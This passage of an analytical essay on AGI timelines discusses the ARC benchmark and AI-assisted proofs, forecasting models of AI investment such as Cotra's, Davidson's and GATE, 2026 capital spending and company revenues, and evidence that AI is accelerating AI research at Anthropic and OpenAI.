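Dwarkesh Patel raised a version of this reply with Chollet in the interview. Patel's friends who expected AGI soon agreed that larger models would not be enough. They thought researchers would have to add deliberate reasoning, but that building it on top of a language model would be fairly straightforward and take a couple of years. Chollet answered that reasoning was the hard part and that scaling up the model's memory was the easy part.

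An economic reply is that companies buy so much computing power because language models attract customers and investors. Without them, researchers might have explored more ideas but had far fewer chips to test them on. The boom may also help critics of language models raise money. Brown University reported that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion, though that is very little beside the hundreds of billions that LeCun says the industry has staked on language models.

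### The ARC puzzles as a test

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to resist memorisation. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a pattern, from which the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. The contest was meant to "redirect more AI research focus" towards designs that might lead to AGI, according to its website, as quoted in Freethink's *LLMs are a dead end to AGI, says François Chollet*. Knoop also proposed a way to judge whether language models had reached a plateau. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, he thought a plateau would become more plausible the longer ARC went unsolved.

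AI systems soon scored highly on ARC. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the second version of the puzzles rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The third version, a set of video games with no stated rules or goals, came out in March 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% that month to 7.78% by July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting models to the games, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between moves.

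The way these systems succeeded partly supports Chollet. In the 2024 interview he had recommended searching for small programs that solve each puzzle, with a neural network suggesting where to look. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that works somewhat like this. Several AI agents write programs for the second version of the puzzles, test them and revise the answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used them to plan. Gary Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

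But both systems are built on language models, and they arrived a little over two years after the interview, about when Patel's friends had expected. On this test, Chollet was largely right about what was missing but underestimated how quickly researchers could add it to a language model. The results do not show that AGI is equally close, because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the puzzles cover a small part of that.

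Neglected methods also did better than their funding would suggest. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a purely symbolic system that scored 13% on public puzzles from the second version, about the same as the top three scores of 2025 on the private puzzles, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combining it with the previous year's winning neural network raised the score to 32% on the contest's leaderboard. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Anthropic's Claude models helped them with code and research, so language models can speed up work on rival approaches even while drawing people away from it.

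### The mathematical discoveries

Mathematics is a harder test of whether language models are a dead end. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years, and in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

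These results are strong evidence against a general plateau, but people disagree about how far the results extend beyond mathematics. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the work needed an exceptional mathematician's guidance, along with Lean and its huge library of existing mathematics, and that medicine and business have nothing similar. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI.

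The argument about missing ideas depends largely on whether AI can produce new concepts as well as proofs. Benson-Tilsen had said AGI would look much closer if AI devised, on its own, many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those of their colleagues. It is unclear whether the Riemann proof contains such concepts, because hardly anyone can read it. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at about 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. A shorter version might show whether the proof contains a new idea or a very long combination of familiar ones.

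### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch a fourth version of its ARC-AGI benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, which may make it a better test of invention. If language models do well on it and also start producing concepts that scientists adopt, the number of human researchers pursuing other directions would matter less to when AGI arrives. If the models keep failing while spending rises, and progress remains limited to work that a computer can check, Chollet and LeCun would have a stronger case that a missing idea is holding AI back.

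Even then, they would have to show that concentration caused a delay. The best evidence would be a rival approach that overtakes language models with modest funding, using methods and chips that were available years earlier. If AMI Labs succeeded in this way, the number of years those methods and chips had been available would give a rough estimate of the delay. If its success depended on chips that companies developed for language models, or on AI that writes its code, the language-model boom might have brought the date forward.

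## Investment that rises as AI improves

Any forecast based on computing power needs an assumption about future spending. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that spending would follow a fixed schedule. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model in which spending speeds up once AI becomes useful enough. Epoch AI's 2025 model calculates how much it would be worth spending. Each model includes more detail than the last about how funders respond to AI progress, and investment since 2024 provides a first check on all three.

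### A schedule written in advance

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone concerns economic effects, whereas AGI concerns ability. Cotra first estimated how much computing power the training would take with the algorithms of 2020, mostly by comparison with brains and evolution. That amount then had to become affordable:

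affordable effective compute = money for the largest training run × computing power per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Cotra set the money as follows:

- $1 billion in 2025
- doubling every two years until 2040, which takes it to about $180 billion
- slower growth after that, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and then growth in line with that economy, at about 3% a year

For the United States in 2026, the ceiling would be a little over $300 billion.

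Cotra reached these figures by estimating how much a company would pay for a whole project to build transformative AI, and what share would go on the final training run. This took into account how funders would react to a valuable technology, but only in advance. Spending in the model would keep doubling on schedule even if AI stopped improving in 2030.

*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects that the schedule rests on many assumptions, any of which could be wrong. One is that companies will see a clear incentive to build a transformative model. The post describes this assumption as an upper bound rather than a median estimate.

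A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much the assumed growth in spending matters. Its 80 superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their forecasts implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years until 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090, and spending growth contributed more to the change than any other input. The superforecasters did not themselves predict 2090, and they would probably have rejected Cotra's model. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance by 2070.

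Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra reasoned from what a transformative system would be worth. Cotra's method gave the closer estimate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. That is about 40% of Cotra's figure for 2025, but 11 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024.

### Davidson's wake-up

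Davidson's model simulates the world economy in small steps of time. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that it has one equation for producing goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each combines capital, human labour and effective compute, and the results feed into the next step:

1. People invest part of the economy's output in chips, research and training.
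2. The largest training run uses more effective compute.
3. The resulting AI can do a larger share of tasks, in research as well as in the rest of the economy.
4. Output grows and research speeds up, which allows more investment.

In the model, spending at first rises at roughly its recent pace. Once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, investors and governments "wake up" to its potential, and spending grows faster.

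Davidson ran the simulation many times with different settings, and the median date for AGI was 2045. AGI here means AI that could readily automate all cognitive labour, a stricter standard than "most economically valuable work". In the runs where AGI arrived before 2100, the median *takeoff*, the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, was 3.6 years.

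The short takeoff depends heavily on feedback. Open Philanthropy's abstract of Davidson's report gives a best guess that going from 20% to 100% takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the original interactive version of the model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the increase would take ten years. In the simulation, extra investment and AI's own contribution to research together make progress nearly three times as fast.

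The timing of the wake-up is less reliable. If a forecaster raises the effective compute needed for full automation to a thousand times Davidson's assumption but leaves the requirement for 20% automation unchanged, the wake-up comes about two and a half years earlier. The code calculates the requirement for the easiest tasks from the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements, so a wider gap lowers the requirement for the first few per cent of tasks. Making the hardest tasks harder gives investors no obvious reason to become excited sooner.

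Davidson acknowledged the larger problem that the model does not represent companies' incentives to invest. In the model, spending accelerates at the threshold whether or not it earns a profit. Davidson suggested that if AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might be unable to raise much more than $5 billion for a training run, even after many people had recognized AI's potential. Takeoff would then be slower.

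Something like a wake-up has since happened. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. This is spending on long-lived assets, which increasingly means data centres and chips.

| Year | Capital expenditure of the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
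|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (company forecasts) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (the paper's estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The total was flat between 2022 and 2023, then rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The figures include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that spending is unlikely to explain such a sudden change.

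Investment seems to have surged before AI reached Davidson's threshold. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of the model, guesses that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. The share across the whole economy was probably lower. If so, investors were responding to the automation they expected, and a model that ties the surge to actual automation will predict it too late.

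The revision also used newer data on AI progress, with effective compute growing about twelvefold a year. These data and the estimate of current automation moved the date of full automation from about 2040 under the original central settings to about 2030. In the revision's central scenario, most of society starts to take AGI seriously during 2026.

The revision also assumed that limited funding would start to slow the growth of computing power, because by around 2030 each leading company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and a similar amount on serving customers. Spending on that scale seemed unlikely unless AGI looked very close. Yet *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026. Much of that pays for services other than training AI, but it suggests that investors will tolerate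 larger budgets than the revision assumed.

### GATE's planner

Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) model fills the gap that Davidson described. An imaginary planner controls the world economy and chooses how much to invest in AI each year, rather than following a schedule or threshold. Three modules, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), calculate the consequences of that choice.

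The *AI development* module turns money into effective compute. The planner can buy chips, chip factories and data centres, or pay for research that makes hardware and algorithms more efficient. Research has diminishing returns, and it costs extra to expand capacity quickly.

The *automation* module divides effective compute between training AI and running it. More compute for either lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The compute for running AI also determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task that AI can do. Users of the model can assume either that people who lose their jobs all move to the remaining tasks or that they all leave the workforce.

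The *macroeconomic* module combines human and digital workers with capital and natural resources to produce the world's output. The planner divides this output three ways:

output = consumption + investment in ordinary capital + investment in AI

Investment in AI goes back into the first module. The planner chooses the whole path of investment to make consumption as valuable as possible over time. In simplified form, the planner maximises:

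sum over all years *t* of *u*(consumption in year *t*) / (1 + ρ)^*t*

Here *u* measures how much people benefit from a given level of consumption, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. A dollar invested in AI reduces consumption today and increases it later. The planner invests until another dollar would do as much good consumed today as invested in AI.

In the standard version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows exactly how much automation each increase in effective compute will bring, so it invests heavily long before AI has produced much. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), reports that investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. Even under conservative assumptions, the world could have enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks. During this automation,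 the economy would grow at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year.

With the default settings, the planner immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. The five companies' forecasts for 2026 total about 4% of that. Epoch AI calls the planner's allocation unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as a description of how investment and automation interact.

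### Why real investors spend less

The planner's choice makes sense given what the planner knows. As a hypothetical example, suppose full automation would add $100 trillion a year to world output, roughly doubling it. If a burst of spending now brought automation forward by one year, the world would gain an extra $100 trillion about ten years from now. Discounted at 5% a year, that is worth about $61 trillion today, so spending $20 trillion to get it is a bargain. (The calculation ignores the fact that extra income benefits people less when they are richer, which GATE takes into account.)

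An investor who gives the plan only a 25% chance of working would value it at about $15 trillion and refuse to pay $20 trillion. Uncertainty also gives investors a reason to wait, because they will learn more from next year's models about how much computing power automation needs. GATE has an optional add-on in which the planner starts with beliefs about how much effective compute it takes to automate tasks and revises them as results come in, which leads to more moderate investment. This add-on is the closest thing in the three models to a reaction function that includes learning from AI progress.

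If a company that pays for the breakthrough can keep only a tenth of the gains, the most it would spend falls to about $1.5 trillion. Companies lose some of the gains because rivals copy their ideas and customers keep much of the value when prices fall. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. GATE's other add-on covers part of this problem. The user chooses how much of research's benefit to others the planner ignores, and the planner therefore invests less than would be best for society.

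The planner can also redirect a fifth of the world's output without raising money, while a company has to persuade lenders and shareholders, who can refuse or demand a higher return. GATE does include the extra cost of building quickly, but investment in its baseline still jumps to 20% of output, so the real obstacles must be more severe or of a different kind. Microsoft, for instance, had money it could not spend in time. Fitzgerald reports that it cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

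GATE also assumes that AI can eventually automate every task given enough computing power and innovation. Investors who take seriously Chollet's argument that language models lack something essential would have another reason to invest less.

Competition could push spending the other way. The planner has no rivals, but real companies may each build enough data centres to win the same customers, so total investment could be higher than a single well-informed owner would choose.

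### Reading beliefs from spending

GATE calculates investment from what AI will be worth. Wachter and Wachter start from actual investment and work out what companies must believe about AI for the spending to make sense, an approach economists call *revealed preference*.

Their model gives the AI sector a standard production equation:

AI output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

*K* is the sector's capital, such as data centres and chips, and *z* is its productivity. Companies add capital until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover wear and the return investors require. In this equation, the most profitable amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so companies that want *M* times as much capital must believe that productivity has risen by a factor of *M*.

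To find *M*, the authors need the amount of capital before the boom. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion the companies spent in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The original stock was then $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027, the five companies will invest $2,452 billion if the forecasts in the table hold. In the model, they replace a quarter of the old stock in the first year and expand it to its new size. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

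2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*M* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *M*]

Solving this gives *M* ≈ 2.7. If AI productivity has risen by less than that, some of the investment will lose money.

A 2.7-fold rise is much larger than most economists' estimates of AI's effects imply, but it falls well short of AGI. If nothing further happened, it would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and make AI about 8% of the economy. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could therefore approve of all the spending planned up to 2027.

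To represent more dramatic outcomes, Wachter and Wachter add a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. If both happened, GDP would be 58 percentage points higher by 2030 than otherwise. They call this the singularity scenario and give it a 25% chance. That probability follows from their choice of 50% for each boom, which represents the greatest possible uncertainty, rather than from the investment data. Even this scenario falls short of the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei has described, which they estimate would require roughly three further booms.

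The estimate of 2.7 also depends on spending that has not happened yet. The figure for 2027 makes up 44% of the four-year total, and no company has issued formal guidance for that year. If spending in 2027 matched the forecast for 2026, *M* would be about 2.4.

A more basic limitation is that spending reveals what managers believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the late 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Companies competing for a market that only a few can win may also invest more than their shared expectations justify. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor. The required increase ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so the spending still implies large expectations. Spending could also understate expectations, since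 cautious managers, or companies protecting a monopoly, would invest less than their beliefs justified.

Forecasters risk counting the same investment twice. High spending makes early AGI more likely because it buys computing power. It may also be evidence that company leaders, who see unreleased models, expect rapid progress. But if those leaders rely on the same published trends as everyone else, their spending adds no new information about the technology, and a forecaster who moves the date earlier for both reasons will move it too far.

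### Success and disappointment in 2026

Better AI does more useful work, which brings in revenue and attracts investment, and the investment pays for better AI. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's framework, describes this loop. The loop can also run in reverse. When a model disappoints, customers spend less, investors become cautious, and developers have less money to build the next one.

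Disappointing results can delay AGI by more than good results bring it forward. Suppose again that AGI needs a thousand times today's effective compute and that effective compute grows tenfold in the first year. At a constant pace, AGI arrives in three years. Measured in powers of ten, growth is 1 in the first year and must total 3. If good results make each year's growth 20% larger than the last, AGI arrives after about 2.6 years, roughly five months early. If disappointing results make each year's growth 20% smaller than the last, it arrives after about 4.1 years, roughly 13 months late.

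The difference is greater for harder targets. In the disappointing case, the yearly figures (1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on) never add up to more than 5. If AGI needed a millionfold increase, it would never arrive unless something revived growth. This is one reason timeline distributions should have a long right tail.

During 2026 the success loop was stronger overall. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft forecast combined capital expenditure of about $640 billion for the year. By October their forecasts totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, and they had spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) found strong demand for AI in the October results of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

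Anthropic is the clearest example of results attracting money. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company went public in November and raised $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in one quarter to 47% in the next, though even the slower rate would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year if it continued. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed computing power bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts, so some of the extra money went on higher prices rather than more computing power.

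OpenAI shows how the loop can reverse for one company. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This was 20% below the company's own expectations, partly because customers responded badly to its latest model. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and the valuation it wanted.

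The reaction spread to companies that supply computing power. On the day after the report, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 8%, and those in CoreWeave, which rents out data centres for AI, fell 12%. The report explains only part of Nvidia's fall, because the company had other troubles that week after a Senate hearing with its chief executive. In a clearer case in October, AI shares dropped on news that OpenAI's revenue was much lower than investors had believed, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. The shares fell even though no model had become less capable.

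A disappointing model from one company may hardly delay the first AGI. Customers who dislike OpenAI's model can buy from Anthropic or Google, and investors can follow them. The delay would be much longer if buyers lost interest in AI altogether, as British research funders did after the Lighthill report, but total investment in 2026 shows no sign of that.

Long contracts also delay the effect of bad news. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the plan makes sense only if revenue grows enormously. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of this is subject to conditions or termination rights, and that some payments run until 2045. The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further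 payments for computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Under these contracts, Anthropic has still agreed to pay roughly $680 billion whether or not its next models succeed. OpenAI could also keep spending for a time after a setback. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it holds $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate. A disappointing model in late 2026 might therefore have little effect on computing power in 2027 and a much larger one on how many data centres companies order for 2029 or 2030. This would barely delay AGI if it arrived before then. Otherwise, the delay would come in years when physical limits on power and chips may also be slowing growth. Contracts could also make a downturn more abrupt, because a company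 that cannot cut its spending gradually may have to default or renegotiate everything at once.

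## AI companies' use of AI in their own research

Besides raising more money, AI companies can speed up research by using their newest models to help build the next ones. Whitfill and colleagues left this feedback loop out of their formula, but METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that it has begun. Researchers disagree about how strong it is.

### What the companies decide

The loop in which AI helps develop better AI depends on managers, who decide when staff may use a new model, which work to hand over to it, and how much computing power to use for research rather than for customers.

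Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spent each day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. The figure was near zero in February 2026, about $150 in June and about $600 by late August, or roughly $150,000 over a working year at the August rate. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when employees got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, progress within the company depended more on when employees got access to the model than on when the public did.

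Outsiders know little about how AI companies divide their computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. They found no data on how much any company uses to run AI as a researcher.

### When the loop sustains itself

AI that helps with research speeds up progress, but progress may not keep accelerating, because new ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for progress that speeds up even if outside inputs, such as human staff and training compute, stop growing.

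The condition for it follows from the earlier equation for algorithmic progress. Let *R* be total research effort, which combines people, AI and experiments:

growth of *A* ∝ *R*^λ / *A*^β

Suppose algorithmic efficiency *A* rises by 1%, and the better AI that results increases research effort by *k*%. The top of the fraction rises by about λ*k*% and the bottom by about β%. Growth speeds up if the top rises more, which means:

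(λ/β) × *k* > 1

*k* depends on how much algorithmic progress improves AI's capabilities and how much research effort those capabilities add. If *k* is below 1, growth fades unless something else increases. If *k* is 1, growth stays steady, and if it is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

For example, suppose λ and β both equal 1 and algorithms become twice as efficient. Keeping the same pace of progress now takes twice the research effort. If the improved AI triples research effort, the next doubling of efficiency takes two-thirds as long as the last. If it raises research effort by only 50%, the next doubling takes a third longer than the last, even though AI is helping more than before.

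Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) derived a general condition that covers several loops at once, including those that run through revenue and investment. Their condition uses a matrix *M*, in which each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one input rise when the stock of another rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself when:

ρ(*M*) > 1

Here ρ(*M*) is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Under some simplifying assumptions, Cunningham and colleagues reduce this to a requirement that the strength of the algorithm loop plus the strength of the loops that run through revenue exceed 1. Investment could therefore make up for an algorithm loop that falls somewhat short of 1, though more slowly.

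Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the algorithm loop, measuring AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them implied a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the loop was too weak to sustain acceleration, but it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

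Fast progress does not prove that the threshold has been crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. More productive research can speed up progress without changing whether this number is above or below 1, so a company could double its pace while the number stays below 1 and the self-improvement loop fades.

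### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

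The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

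When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace, could fit the data from public models alone. That explanation is hard to defend once unreleased models are included. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

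Readers can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached any conclusion.

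Private evidence had already changed METR's view of one company statement. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

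### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no agreed view. AI was mostly helping people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

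If AI really is responsible for doubling the pace, it must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic:

1. Progress comes from training compute as well as algorithms. If each normally supplies half and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows a range of two to three times.
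2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so research labour must increase by a factor of four to nine.
3. Several months of faster progress have used up easier ideas, so the factor needed now may be about ten.

A factor of ten here means that each researcher does ten days' work every day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in one another's way.

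In October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which roughly matches Cotra's figure. However, METR collected these estimates from emoji reactions in informal polls and treated them as very loose evidence. The Decoder reports that a March survey of 130 employees gave a median of four times, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

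Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% by adding a company decision that the simple calculation leaves out. Once AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. One model that Tadepalli uses is:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share gives 44% for AI's labour. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, but infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from data on how much the company added.

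The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic gave researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI prompted the increase, but managers could have used the chips for something else. A forecaster who attributes all the resulting progress to AI will miss the effect of the managers' decision, while counting the chips as a separate cause may lead a forecaster to wrongly assume that the researchers would have received them anyway.

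Another explanation gives AI's help with research a much smaller role. In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method. This explanation fits the public scores, but it can't account for whatever METR saw in the redacted evidence.

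### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Data from OpenAI show a sharper break, though on a narrower measure, *pretraining loss*, which is its models' error in predicting text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain left out an unreleased internal model and fitted two straight lines to the other results. The lines meet in February 2026. The logarithm of the models' perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

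The chart does not show why this happened, but the timing fits gw's explanation of delayed scaling and stored-up research. The break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the result of two years of research. The next large model came five or six months later, enough time for another big training run. If gw is right, part of the improvement came from a backlog that OpenAI can use only once.

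A sevenfold change in loss does not mean that AI's abilities are growing seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no matching break. METR researchers hypothesized in December that differences in how well models use longer outputs could explain the gap between loss and capability measures.

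### From automation to dates

The AI Futures Model uses evidence about automation to forecast when AI milestones will arrive. It first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) needs. It then simulates how AI's coding labour and research taste speed up algorithmic progress, which makes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and later milestones arrive sooner.

The version in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* can set the AC requirement in three ways, using time horizons, AI companies' revenue or *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters preferred uplift, and they illustrated it with a simple calculation. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were:

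- a current uplift of 2, which leaves 1
- a doubling time of five months
- an uplift of 20 for an AC, which leaves 19

Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. With the full model and a weighted mix of the three methods, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

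The inputs to such a calculation are uncertain. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 2x uplift from AI lay between the results of a METR study, which found 1.04x to 1.2x, and an Anthropic survey, in which employees' answers averaged 4x. METR thought its own result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were more likely to avoid the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift.

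In November the forecasters calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Their August model had hardly allowed for this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore tried several ways of forecasting SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
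| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
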